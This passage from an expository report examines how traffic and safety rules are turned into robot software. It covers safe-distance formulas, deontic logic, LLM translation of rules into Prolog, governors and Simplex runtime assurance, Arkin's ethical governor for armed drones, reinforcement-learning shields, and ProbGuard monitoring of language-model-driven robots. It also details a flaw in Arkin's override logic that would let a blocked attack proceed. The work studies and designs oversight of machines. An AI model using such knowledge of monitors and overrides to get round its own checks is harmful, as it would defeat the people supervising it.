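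The formula also depends on an assumption that is easily left out when someone copies it. It compares only where the two cars stop. If the earlier braking rates are swapped, so that the follower brakes at 8 m/s² and the leader at 6, the formula gives a safe gap of 11.25 m, but the cars would still collide. Four seconds after the leader starts braking, both would be down to 6 m/s and the follower would have gained 12 m. Maierhofer and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the vehicle ahead always brakes harder.

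Rizaldi and colleagues verified their safe-distance checker by formal proof. This is a good way to find mistakes of this kind, but it cannot establish that 8 m/s² is the right assumption about the car in front.

The same figures suggest that three seconds is long enough after a cut-in. If a driver pulls in 10 m ahead of the robot car when both are travelling at 30 m/s, the gap is 38.75 m too short on the first set of assumptions. The required gap shrinks quickly as the robot car slows, because braking distance depends on the square of speed. If the robot car immediately brakes at a gentle 2 m/s² and the other car keeps its speed, the robot car complies again after about 2.8 seconds. If it needs a full second to react, it has to brake at about 3 m/s² to comply within three seconds. Another of Maierhofer and colleagues' rules, also derived from section 4(1), forbids abrupt braking without a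 reason. In its plain-language version, a gap that is too short counts as a reason, so the two rules are compatible.

The printed formula for that second rule contains a mistake. It defines needless braking as "if the car is slowing down, then certain conditions hold", when the definition should be "the car is slowing down, and certain conditions hold". In this logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so the printed definition counts a car that is not braking at all as braking needlessly. The team's software evidently did not apply the formula as printed, since about 95 per cent of the vehicles passed. The plain-language version, which lawyers could check, was correct, and the mistake came in afterwards.

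The tests used recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, each several seconds long, and the main set came from drones above German motorways. About 63 per cent of the vehicles kept the safe distance throughout, 78 per cent kept to the speed limits and 37 per cent met all eight of the rules that the team could test. Because the formula has to hold at every moment, one brief lapse counts the same as constant tailgating. The results suggest that a robot car obeying the formula would drive differently from many of the people around it, but they cannot show whether the formula matches the law, because no court had judged these drivers.

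Another formula for safe following might look just as reasonable but miss the purpose of section 4(1). In *MakSafe*, Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues (2026) check that a car stays more than two seconds away from a collision, assuming the vehicle ahead keeps its present acceleration. One advantage of their method is that it doesn't rely on checks at fixed time steps, which can miss what happens in between. Another is that it treats "the vehicle ahead" as depending on which lane the car takes next. But two cars driving one metre apart at a steady 30 m/s would pass, because the method leaves out the sudden braking that the statute is about, and without it the cars never meet.

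### The word "generally"

Section 4(1) applies only "generally". A contribution to the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) discusses exceptions such as vehicles in a convoy and cars moving off after waiting in traffic. It gives one formula for certain compliance and another for certain violation, and leaves the remaining cases undecided rather than defining "generally" completely. The partial condition for a certain violation is that neither vehicle belongs to a convoy and the speed is above 10 m/s. The paper treats the stopping distance in the same way, because it depends on tyres, road surface, weather and temperature.

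Suppose lawyers agree that at 30 m/s a gap under 11 m behind another car is always too short and one over 48.75 m is always enough. Only a court could decide whether a driver who left 30 m was too close. A robot car can avoid the question by keeping a gap of 50 m. In this respect its builder has an easier job than a prosecutor, who has to deal with whatever the driver actually did.

Keeping the robot within the settled core of a rule is probably the best available way to handle open texture, and it requires no judgement from the robot. It stops working when another duty conflicts with it, for example when holding back would leave the car stopped across a junction.

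### Exceptions, permissions and broken duties

Section 4(1) has few exceptions, so an engineer can write them into the condition. This is harder to do for a solid white line. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, list twenty rules that they derived from German court decisions about this marking. Under one, neither a vehicle nor its cargo may stick out over a solid centre line. Under another, properly stowed cargo may stick out if traffic on the right would otherwise be in danger and oncoming traffic would not. If an engineer adds every such ruling to a single condition, the formula soon becomes too long for anyone to check.

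Defeasible deontic logic handles this better. "Deontic" means that the logic has operators for obligation and permission, and a prohibition is an obligation not to do something. "Defeasible" means that a rule's conclusion stands unless a stronger rule defeats it. The two cargo rules would look like this:

- Rule A: if there is a solid centre line, cargo must not stick out over it.
- Rule B: if there is a solid centre line, the cargo is properly stowed, traffic on the right would otherwise be in danger and oncoming traffic would not, cargo may stick out.
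- Rule B outranks Rule A.

The program first finds the rules whose conditions are true. If only Rule A applies, the prohibition stands. If both apply, their conclusions conflict, and Rule B takes precedence because it ranks higher. Without a ranking, neither conclusion follows in many versions of the logic, so the engineer has to supply a default. When a court recognises another exception, the engineer adds a Rule C with its own rank, without changing A or B.

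Researchers have used priorities in this way for overtaking rules in Queensland, according to the literature review in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021). Such a priority determines which rule governs a case. When two rules both govern a case and the robot cannot obey both, the rules need a different kind of ranking.

Some duties arise only when somebody breaks another. A driver must not hit a parked car, but one who does must stop and leave contact details. The temporal formula "never collide" becomes false on impact and stays false for the rest of the drive. An engineer can add a second formula that requires the car to stop after a collision. This may be enough for the robot to act correctly, but the formula does not show that stopping is a remedy for an earlier breach. A deontic logic can link the duties in a chain, so that the program tracks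 which duty the robot has broken and which one now applies, a record that would be useful to a court or an insurer.

Deontic logic is better when it is hard to determine which duty applies, as with rules that have many exceptions or that legislators and courts often change. If the duty is clear but checking the robot's movement against it many times a second is hard, temporal logic is better. A robot car could use both, with defeasible rules to select the duties in force and a temporal formula to check compliance with each one.

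### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested how much interpretation a purely numerical rule needs. They gave 52 programmers the speeds recorded during one hour-long commute and the speed limits on the route. Each programmer separately wrote a program to issue speeding tickets. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the results ranged from no tickets to one ticket for every sensor reading above the limit.

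Much of the difference came from what the programmers counted as one offence. If a car speeds for a minute and the sensor takes a reading every second, a program could issue sixty tickets or one. If the speed drops below the limit for a single reading, one offence might become two. The programmers also had to decide how much speeding to tolerate. The car had exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to the limit.

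The programmers were third-year computer science students at the US military academy at West Point, and they had two weeks. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes three groups: one had to implement "the letter of the law", a second received a written specification reviewed by a lawyer and a computer scientist, and a third received the specification and a spoken briefing. Students in the first group in particular found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. The researchers later asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), all but one said no, and she would accept it only if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

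This experiment exaggerates the difficulty for a robot that controls its own speed, because a car that stays below the limit never has to work out how many offences it has committed. The question of tolerance still applies. A car that aims for exactly 30 km/h will sometimes go faster downhill, so its builder must either accept a small excess or set the target a little lower. Red-light cameras involve a similar choice. The cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, according to *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015).

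### Adding a lawyer to the team

Many scholars recommend that lawyers help write legal software. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) observed fifteen teams. Nine had only programmers, and six paired a programmer with a law student. Each team had up to five hours to turn an excerpt from US bankruptcy law into a website that shows people which of their debts will survive bankruptcy. The excerpt covers debts from fraud, family support and student loans. A court can cancel a student loan if repaying it would cause "undue hardship".

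One part of this law clearly requires a separate answer for each debt. Only two of the fifteen tools got this right, one from each type of team. Some tools stopped asking questions after the first "yes", so a user who owed child support got no answer about a student loan. Several programmers concluded that a fraudster could escape his debts by taking out a student loan. One said this didn't seem right, but thought it was how the law was written.

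The law students generally explained the law correctly when they talked about it, but made errors when they passed it on. Their outlines and flowcharts often left out what the program should do after a given answer, and in half of the mixed teams the law student took no part in testing. The successful pair taught each other. The law student learned enough programming to write the logic as "if" and "else" instructions, and the programmer asked about the court cases.

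None of the programmer-only teams noticed that "undue hardship" was legally ambiguous. Six repeated the phrase to the user, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left the exception out. All six law students saw the ambiguity, but five resolved it with a stricter test than the courts apply. Several replaced a "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although judges have cancelled loans for people above that line and allow debtors small comforts such as a pet. The sixth refused to automate the question and had the tool send users to a lawyer.

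The participants did not recognise the errors in their tools. Fifteen of the nineteen programmers were willing to let court clerks use their tool to decide real cases, but none of the six law students were.

The teams were students working for a few hours, whereas a car manufacturer has years and a testing department. Fifteen teams are also too few to show whether adding a lawyer helps. Still, most of the tools failed on the clear part of the law, so choosing a clear rule does not guarantee a correct translation. The tendency towards strictness matters less for some robots than for others. A car that keeps too large a gap mostly wastes time, but a dispensing robot that is too strict about who may have a medicine could leave a patient in pain.

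### Translation by language models

Translating laws by hand is slow, so researchers have tried giving the job to language models. Zin and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to translate their twenty white-line rules into Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and logical rules. They compared three methods:

| Method | Correct | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English rules, with 19 worked examples | 12 of 20 | 40% |
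| Rules in simplified, structured English, with 19 worked examples | 11 of 20 | 45% |
| Plain English rules, no examples, instructions to work in four stages | 15 of 20 | 25% |

In the four-stage method, the model first identified who must or must not do what. It then described the traffic scene, including facts that the rule takes for granted, wrote the logic, and set out the result with an explanation. Because so few rules were tested, the method's lead over the others could be partly luck. Even 25 per cent is a high error rate for a set of rules that must all be right. If mistakes were independent, a set of nine rules, the number Maierhofer and colleagues published, would have about a 7.5 per cent chance of containing no mistakes.

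Some small errors were serious. For a lane marked for traffic going straight ahead or turning left, one translation had "and" instead of "or". All three methods failed on a rule that forbids drivers to start overtaking when the lane is so narrow that they would have to cross the line. Rules such as "stop until the light turns green" tended to become permanent prohibitions, because Prolog has no built-in operators for time. The model captured many exceptions but did not consistently establish which rule took precedence. A Prolog program with mistakes like these can still run without giving the engineer an error message.

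GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Better translation would not solve the problem with "safe distance". The model produced a term of that name without a number, and the text it was translating doesn't give one. A stronger model could suggest braking rates of 6 and 8 m/s² and give good reasons for them, but someone with the authority would still have to adopt them.

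Lawyers can write test cases with agreed answers before they see any code, whoever translates the rule. For section 4(1), these might include a car following a lorry at 40 m, two vehicles in a convoy, a queue moving off at a green light and a van that pulled in two seconds ago. In the bankruptcy study, a test case with a debtor who had both child support arrears and a student loan would have revealed which tools stopped at the first "yes".

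## Placing the rule in the robot's software

Once the hospital's engineers have a correct formula, they have to decide which part of the cart's software will apply it. They can put the rule in the planner (the program that chooses the route), in a governor that checks the planner's proposals, in a runtime monitor with a backup controller, or in a separate safety controller. Suppose the cart is moving at 1.5 m/s and the planner proposes a turn into a side corridor. A patient on crutches is standing one metre from the new path. The rule forbids the cart to move while anyone is within 1.5 metres of its path, so the cart must not make the turn.

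### One turn in four designs

A planner usually generates many candidate routes and scores each for speed and smoothness. A planner that contains the rule discards the turn before scoring and picks the best remaining option, such as waiting at the corner or taking another corridor. It can do this because it has the map, a prediction of where the patient is going and all the alternatives. Rules with long lists of exceptions also fit best in the planner, because no other part of the software has as much information.

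The drawback is that the rule becomes part of the largest and most complicated program on the cart. An error elsewhere in the planner can disable the rule, and an illegal route then goes straight to the motors. Planning also takes time. If the planner produces a new route twice a second and a patient steps out just after one is ready, the cart can travel up to 75 cm before the next route takes the patient into account.

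A governor receives only the planner's finished proposal and the facts that the rules mention. It calculates that a person is within 1.5 metres of the new path and blocks the turn. At twenty checks a second, the cart moves 7.5 cm between checks. The governor can be a short program that works with any planner, so engineers can test it or prove it correct separately. But it cannot suggest another route, and unless it reports why it blocked the turn, the planner may keep proposing the same one while the cart stands in people's way. If the motors respond only to commands that the governor has approved, the cart stops when the governor crashes, whereas if the governor can only send a veto, the cart keeps driving without protection.

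A runtime monitor calculates whether a simple backup controller could still keep the cart within the rule if the planner stayed in control a moment longer. Here the backup only brakes. Braking at 1 m/s², it needs about 1.1 metres to stop the cart, so the monitor can let the turn begin and switch to the backup only when the cart is slightly more than that distance from the area where the rule forbids it to move. A monitor interferes with the planner less than a governor does, but if it switches too late, even a perfect backup will fail.

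Engineers call this arrangement Simplex. Lui Sha and colleagues developed it at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. Its great advantage is that engineers only have to prove that the backup is safe from every state in which it might take over, and that the monitor always switches in time. They don't have to prove anything about the planner. Sha's best-known example was the Boeing 777, which had new and sophisticated flight control software, with a second controller based on the older 747 as a backup. Aviation engineers now call the general approach runtime assurance. In 2017 the standards body ASTM International published a practice for applying it to drones whose main software is too complex to certify. Fighter aircraft also use runtime assurance to avoid flying into the ground.

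A safety-rated controller is a small separate computer, usually with its own laser scanner and a direct connection to the brakes. The rating means it meets a standard that limits how often it may fail dangerously. It receives no information about the planned turn. When something enters a fixed zone around the cart, the controller brakes, typically within about a tenth of a second. It cannot distinguish a patient from a door frame, so a zone that reached 1.5 metres to each side would stop the cart at any ordinary doorway. The engineers have to shrink the zone until it prevents only collisions, and leave the rest of the rule to other software.

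| Place | What it can see | How fast it acts | How easy it is to verify | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Map, predictions, all candidate routes | Once per plan | Very hard | The illegal route reaches the motors |
| Governor | One proposed action and the facts in the rules | Every command | Feasible for the rules themselves | The cart stops if the motors need approval; otherwise it is unprotected |
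| Monitor with backup | Current state and the room left for the backup | Every control cycle | Feasible for the monitor and the backup, unnecessary for the planner | The backup takes over too late or not at all |
| Safety-rated controller | A few signals from its own sensors | Fastest | Easiest | Faults that it detects apply the brakes; others remove the last protection |

A hospital would probably want at least two of these. The planner could normally keep the cart 1.5 metres away from patients, while the safety-rated controller stops it if anything comes within 30 cm. The controller's limit has to be looser than the planner's, because if both were 1.5 metres, small disagreements between the sensors would make the cart brake hard during legal manoeuvres.

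### Arkin's governor for armed robots

Ronald Arkin developed the best-known governor at the Georgia Institute of Technology between 2007 and 2009, with US Army funding. He named it after James Watt's governor, which limited a steam engine's speed. Arkin's governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out, and it can block the attack.

The governor stores each rule as a record that includes a logical condition, a plain-language description, the rule's origin, whether it is a prohibition or an obligation, and whether it is active on the current mission. One prohibition, from the laws of war, applies when the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. The robot keeps such prohibitions in its long-term memory. Its short-term memory holds the rules of engagement, which are the military's own orders about when to use force on a particular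 mission.

An attack has to pass every one of these tests:

1. A person has authorised lethal force for the mission and accepted responsibility for it.
2. The robot's certainty about what the target is exceeds a threshold that people set before the mission.
3. No prohibition applies.
4. At least one obligation applies, such as an order to engage enemy convoys in a marked area.
5. There is a weapon and a release point for which the expected civilian damage is acceptable, given the target's importance.

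If any test fails, the robot does not fire. The governor tells the planning software and the operator which rule blocked the attack, and the robot continues its mission.

Under the unusual fourth test in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009), the mission's rules must require an attack, not merely permit it. A governor with no rules loaded therefore never allows the robot to fire, whereas one that relied only on prohibitions would allow every attack if somebody forgot to load them. The same principle would suit a cart's medicine drawer, which should open only when a prescription calls for it. It would be too strict for the cart's driving, because nobody can write an obligation for every movement down a corridor.

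Arkin's team demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone whose planning software tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, based on a decision by US forces in 2006, enemy fighters had gathered at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the attack. In a second scenario, a convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor searched through weapons and release points until it found a combination that spared both buildings, but the attack might still have killed the people in the taxi.

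The governor uses a table to determine whether civilian damage is acceptable. The rows rank the target's importance from 1 to 5, and the columns give four levels of civilian damage, from none to high. The table allows no civilian damage for a target at level 1, only low damage at level 2, and even high damage at level 5. Arkin's team described these values as hypothetical. Whoever fills in the table, not the governor, judges whether harm to civilians is proportionate, and a second person makes part of that judgement by ranking the target. The design therefore formally meets the 2009 condition, though much can depend on the table's twenty values.

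### Overrides and the responsibility advisor

Arkin and colleagues added a "responsibility advisor" so that people would know what they were authorising. Before a mission, the operator logs in and the program checks the date of their training. It shows the obligations to use force one at a time, with related cases from the news, and the operator has to tick a box for each obligation. Then it shows any prohibitions that have changed since the training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility.

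An experimenter tested the program by playing an inexperienced user in two scenarios, and the program displayed the correct rules both times. The test did not measure whether operators take in the rules displayed, and they may not, since people often accept software licences without reading them.

The operator can also overrule the governor. One person can stop an attack without giving a reason. Forcing an attack that the governor has blocked requires coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and their superior, and the system immediately reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. The designers suggest that it may be wiser to leave out this second kind of override, so that the system can err only towards not firing.

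The logic that combines the two decisions has a weakness. It uses an "exclusive or", so an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator overrides it. If the target then moves next to a mosque, the governor withdraws its permission, but the override is still in place and reverses that refusal, so the robot can fire. The requirement for two people might prevent this, depending on how the programmers implement it. A separate stop signal that can only forbid an attack would remove the problem. Likewise, the emergency button on a hospital cart should only be able to stop the cart.

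### Why the 2009 proposal used it as a model, and Matthias's objection

Weng, Chen and Sun took Arkin's design as a model for Safety Intelligence. The design had clear attractions for them. People supply all the norms, which puts it in their Type 1 category. Software can evaluate its rules without reading a treaty, and the rules restrict the robot's behaviour from outside the part that pursues its goals. The design also gave them a prototype, which their own proposal lacked.

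Care robots pose smaller risks than robots that fire missiles, so the model has to work for those risks as well. In *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, Weng (2017) asked Arkin whether it would, and Arkin thought so. His group was already adapting the governor for people with Parkinson's disease, whose faces can lose expression, which strains their relationship with their carer. The adapted version takes its limits from occupational therapy guides and has the robot step in when, for instance, patient and carer start shouting at each other. Arkin said the hard part was recognising a loss of dignity, which is much less measurable than the distance to a patient on crutches.

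The philosopher Andreas Matthias rejected the idea of an ethical governor in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011). He argued that it confuses laws with moral rules, lacks the conscience and capacity for dissent that morality involves, and hides a clash of interests. An ethical governor is supposed to restrain the army that pays for it, whereas Watt's governor served the engine's owner.

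In an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, Matthias discussed rules of engagement from the Kosovo conflict that Arkin quotes in his book. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects from attack. Another makes an enemy aircraft a legitimate target when it flies within enemy territory, and Matthias reads this as including airliners. He concluded that such contradictory rules cannot bind a robot. He added that military officials write the rules in secret, that an impartial morality would sometimes favour the enemy, and that nobody outside the project can inspect the code. He thought independent people would have to design the moral software and the public would have to be able to read it.

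The contradiction is the easiest point to answer. Arkin's governor checks prohibitions before obligations, so the rule that protects civilians blocks an attack on an airliner even if the other rule requires it. This works as long as the robot recognises the airliner. Contradictions are a more serious problem for governors that must derive a single conclusion from all their rules together. Nallur reports that in an early governor based on formal logic, even simple contradictions made it difficult to guarantee the robot's behaviour.

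Matthias is right that the governor has no conscience. It can refuse an order that breaks a listed prohibition, but not a cruel order that is lawful. Weng, Chen and Sun take this as a premise of the design, since they never wanted the robot to judge its orders. The best response is to keep the robot's job so narrow that conscience rarely matters. Arkin told Weng that people should use such systems only in very narrow situations, such as clearing a building, and not for counter-insurgency. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, a long-time critic of these weapons, partly agrees. In *Robots and respect* he provisionally finds that none of several existing criticisms rules out autonomous weapons in certain constrained roles, though he then develops a further objection of his own.

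The clash of interests has no technical solution, and it also arises in hospitals. A company that markets its carts on delivery speed has a reason to prefer a half-metre margin. A governor applies a self-serving rule as reliably as a fair one, so the hospital needs a way to inspect and change the rules.

### Shields for learned controllers

Arkin kept most machine learning out of his governor. Rules could change only between missions, and the operator had to be told about each change. Many newer robots learn their movements through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher score. The resulting controller has no obvious place where an engineer could add a rule.

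A shield is a kind of governor for such controllers. Engineers compute it beforehand from a formal constraint and a model of the robot's surroundings. The computation starts with a list of every state in which the robot has not broken the constraint. It then deletes each state from which no action is certain to lead to a state on the list, and repeats this until there are no more states to delete. While the robot operates, the shield allows only actions that keep the robot in the remaining states.

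This catches dangers that a check of the next step would miss. Suppose a cart is heading for a closed door. At each step it can keep its speed or change it by one metre per step, and it then moves at the resulting speed. It is five metres from the door, moving at two metres per step, and the learned controller proposes speeding up to three. A simple governor would approve, because the cart would still be two metres short of the door after that step. But the cart could then slow only to two metres per step, which would bring it up to the door, and one step later only to one, so it would hit the door. The shield therefore blocks the acceleration. It would allow the same acceleration from six metres away, because the cart could just stop in time.

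The controller can go on learning behind a shield, and even a badly trained one cannot break the constraint as long as the model is accurate. An accurate model is difficult to build. If it allows a person to appear anywhere at any moment, every state in which the cart moves is deleted, and the cart never leaves its bay. The engineers have to assume some limit, such as a maximum walking speed, and the guarantee fails when a child runs faster. The computation also grows quickly as facts are added to the model. Ten facts, each with ten possible values, produce ten billion states.

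### The consequence engine

The governors above restrict what the robot does, but a robot can also harm someone by doing nothing. Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory addressed this with a "consequence engine", the type of software in the Asimov experiment that Nallur described. Before the robot acts, the engine simulates every available action in a model of the robot and its surroundings, then scores the result for each person and for the robot. One suggested scale is 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into a hole.

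*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) summarises how the engine then chooses. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine allows every action that is safe for the robot. Otherwise it allows only the actions with the least bad result for the human. So a robot that normally keeps out of people's way will drive into the path of someone walking towards a hole, because a collision scores 4 and a fall scores 10. Winfield's team tried this with small wheeled robots, one of which played the human, and the rescuing robot diverted it every time. The rescuer did much less well in trials where two robots played humans in danger.

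People have fixed the values in advance here too, as scores. The robot adds a prediction of consequences, so its conduct depends on how accurate its simulation is. In the humanoid robot that Nallur describes, the consequence engine ran every few seconds, and the hospital cart travels three metres in two seconds. An engine that slow would suit the cart's choice of route better than its emergency braking.

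### What a proof about a governor covers

Testing a governor covers only the situations that the testers thought of. Dennis and colleagues used model checking, in which a program checks every possible run of another program for one that breaks a stated property. For this, they wrote a new version of the consequence engine in Java that always ranked the human's safety above the robot's. The original, written in Python, had combined everything into one weighted score. The proofs apply to the new version, so they do not cover the robots in Bristol.

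The team first checked the engine together with a simulated world, a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step, and two people each had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole at each step. The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that nobody fell into the hole, because people sometimes did. The team then proved the weaker property that if the robot believes a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, that person never falls in.

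The weaker property was proved, but one of the two people still fell in about 72 per cent of cases, while the other never fell. The robot's first move took it to a far corner, close to its goal, which left the hole between it and the person at risk. The robot then had no safe path, so the property still held. The engine simulates only one action at a time, so it cannot avoid a move that leaves the robot with only bad options later. A shield works out those later steps beforehand, which is why it handles the closed door correctly.

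The team also tested the engine outside any specific environment. They gave it four unnamed actions, each of which could have any combination of four results: the human falls, the robot falls, the human has a collision, or the robot has one. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 altogether. In every case, the engine selected an action that let the human fall only when all the other actions did too. It selected an action in which the robot fell only when every alternative involved a fall for the robot or some harm to the human.

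This is a strong result because it covers every possible case of the choice as the team modelled it. But the model allows each kind of outcome only once per action, while the engine adds up the outcomes for all the people present. On the suggested scale, colliding with three people counts as 12 and letting one person fall counts as 10, so the engine would let the person fall. The proof does not rule this out, since the cases it covers never include three collisions.

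The proof also assumes that the simulation predicts correctly, and it takes the order of priorities as given. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge both limits and add that their engine rates a result as equally bad in every context.

### From proving the rules to predicting violations

A program can apply its rule correctly even if the rule is wrong. *Specifying Agent Ethics* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024), a later paper by two members of the team, describes a governor that ranks tasks by Asimov's laws. Model checking showed that the governor chose a task that endangered the robot only when every alternative would have broken one of the two higher laws. As Dennis and Fisher point out, this establishes that the code follows the ranking, but not whether the ranking matches what the people concerned value.

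Their other example is a smart home that should evacuate its residents in a fire. Its software followed the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology that forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The programmers gave the residents' safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. People need light to find their way out in the dark, so the software classed the lights as a bad means to a good end and did not evacuate anyone.

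Each line of that specification looked reasonable, and a resident would probably have approved it. A proof that the code followed the doctrine would also have succeeded. Dennis and Fisher recommend also checking particular scenarios with agreed answers, for example that the house always evacuates people in a fire, day or night. For the cart, the scenarios would include a patient on the floor and a resuscitation team behind it.

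Exhaustive checking works for small governors, but some household robots and experimental driving systems now let a language model choose their actions, and nobody can explore everything such a model might do. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the risk from past behaviour. Their example is a robot cook that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. They record many runs, reduce each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, and count how often one combination leads to another. Of 184 recorded steps from "stove off, robot in the kitchen", 31 (about 17 per cent) led to the stove being on. While the robot works, a monitor uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the robot will stay within the rule, and intervenes when that chance falls below a chosen threshold.

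In driving simulations, the monitor warned of traffic violations and collisions up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a setting that produced no false alarms. Each calculation took about a tenth of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. That is fast enough for a warning several seconds ahead but slow for a last-moment stop. In household tasks, having the monitor prompt the language model to reconsider cut unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent and kept 80 per cent of the completed tasks. Halting the robot cut unsafe behaviour by 94 per cent but left more tasks unfinished.

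These reductions are useful, but they provide a different kind of assurance from the 65,536 cases. The statistical analysis behind *ProbGuard* bounds how far the learned probabilities may be from the true ones, given enough recordings of the same robot. If the manufacturer updates the language model, the old recordings no longer describe the current robot. Prompting the model to reconsider also returns the decision to the component that caused the problem. A builder following the Simplex design would use the early warning to hand control to a simpler routine, such as one that switches off the stove.

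## Giving the rule accurate facts about the world

A governor that has been proved correct can still let a hospital cart pass too close to a patient if the robot's software places her half a metre from where she is standing. The governor compares the planned route with the position it receives, finds more than 1.5 metres between them and approves the move. Engineers use "grounding" to mean the link between a term in a rule, such as "person", and the output of the robot's sensors and models.

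Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, measured how much bad grounding worsens results. They encoded a small set of laws in defeasible deontic logic, which handles ranked exceptions, and used them to restrict the planner of a simulated robot arm. Then they ran the same laws and planner with perfect information.

### A cube, a grid and a forbidden cell

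The arm pushes a 9 cm cube across a grid of three by three cells, each 13.3 cm wide. The cube starts in one of the outer cells and has to reach the cell opposite, so the direct route runs through the centre. The law forbids the centre cell unless a sign is green. While the sign is yellow, the arm must first push the cube into a yellow cell. If the cube has stayed out of the centre until then, the sign turns green. If it hasn't, the sign turns red and the arm must stop. A cube that is in the centre illegally has to leave, which is a repair duty that follows from breaking the rule.

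The program receives a small camera image and the positions of the arm's joints, but not the cube's coordinates. A world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change, estimates the result of each possible push. A smaller network, called a probe, then estimates the cube's position from that prediction. The law therefore applies to an estimate of where the cube will be after a push the arm has not yet made, and both networks can contribute errors. The planner considers sequences of up to three pushes, carries out the first push and then plans again.

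Three versions of the planner, which the team calls agents, used the same networks:

- One ignored the law and took the plan that ended closest to the goal.
- One obeyed the law by discarding every push that would leave the cube in an illegal position, according to the prediction.
- One traded violations against progress. It counted each violation as equivalent to 6.7 cm of extra distance from the goal, so it broke the law when the shortcut was worth more than that.

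Each agent made 400 runs, covering 50 variations of each of eight tasks. A run counted as lawful only if no part of the cube entered an illegal cell.

The obeying agent kept the law in 64.7 per cent of its runs, about 5.9 times the rate of the agent without law. It reached the goal in only 66.2 per cent of runs, compared with 99.8 per cent for the agent without law and 95.8 per cent for the trading agent. This was largely because a violation turned the sign red and stopped the arm. The obeying agent also used its permissions, pushing the cube into the centre on 53.5 per cent of the occasions when the sign was green, compared with 7.4 per cent of the occasions when it could have done so illegally.

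When the obeying agent was given the simulator's true positions instead of the networks' estimates, it kept the law in 93 per cent of runs, about 28 percentage points more than before. The laws, planner and tasks were the same, so the difference came from perception. The other 7 per cent of runs failed for reasons that better perception would not fix, such as the limits of the planner and the simulated environment.

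### Why three centimetres matter

Across all three agents, the predicted position was wrong by 3.1 cm on average. The cube fills most of a 13.3 cm cell, so even when it is centered, each side is only 2.15 cm from the next cell. Suppose the planner aims for the middle of a cell beside the forbidden one and the cube ends up 3.1 cm away from that point. If the error points within about 46 degrees of the forbidden cell, which covers a quarter of all directions, part of the cube will be over the line. Most runs need several pushes, and the cube could cross the line on any of them.

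The errors also varied widely around the average. Half were below 1.9 cm, too small to put a well-centred cube over the line. One in ten was above 6.7 cm, and one in a hundred was above 19 cm, more than the width of a cell. With an error that large, the cube can end up in a different cell from the one the law was applied to.

A simple remedy is to add a safety cushion by having the planner treat the cube as larger than it is, so that a position counts as legal only if it leaves some room for error. With a cushion of 4 cm, which is larger than at least three quarters of the errors, the obeying agent's score rose from 64.7 to 88.7 per cent, recovering about 85 per cent of what it had lost to poor perception. It also reached the goal more often, because the red sign stopped it less often.

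The cushion could not have been much larger, because the cube can leave a gap of at most 4.3 cm beside the forbidden cell if all of it has to stay on the grid. No cushion on such a grid can make up for an error of 19 cm.

The same errors affected the repair duty. It applied to the obeying agent 129 times, but in 68 of those cases (53 per cent) the cube was not in the forbidden cell, so the agent had to repair a violation that had not happened. A compliance rate does not measure the effects of these needless repairs, which could be considerable in a hospital. A cart that wrongly registers itself as blocking a fire door might reverse into a corridor where somebody is walking.

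If the builder applies a cushion everywhere, false repairs become more common, because a cube 3 cm outside the centre would then count as inside. It seems better to use the cube's enlarged size when deciding whether to enter a cell and its real size when deciding whether to leave one.

### One rule, four readings

Perfect perception would still leave a question about what the law forbids. "The cube must not be in the centre cell" could refer to the middle point of the cube or to its whole footprint. It could apply only when the cube is at rest between pushes, or along its entire path. All four combinations are faithful to the sentence. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs under each of them, counting only the rule about the centre cell:

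| Agent | Middle point, at rest | Middle point, whole path | Footprint, at rest | Footprint, whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the law | 35.2% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| Obeys the law | 97.8% | 94.8% | 83.3% | 65.5% |
| Trades violations | 68.0% | 55.7% | 49.7% | 44.8% |

The obeying agent could therefore score from 65.5 to 97.8 per cent for the same cube movements, depending on how the rule is read. In about 18 per cent of its runs, the cube always stopped in a legal position but clipped the centre cell during a push. Its advantage over the agent without law also depends on the reading, and falls from nearly sixfold to less than threefold under the most lenient one.

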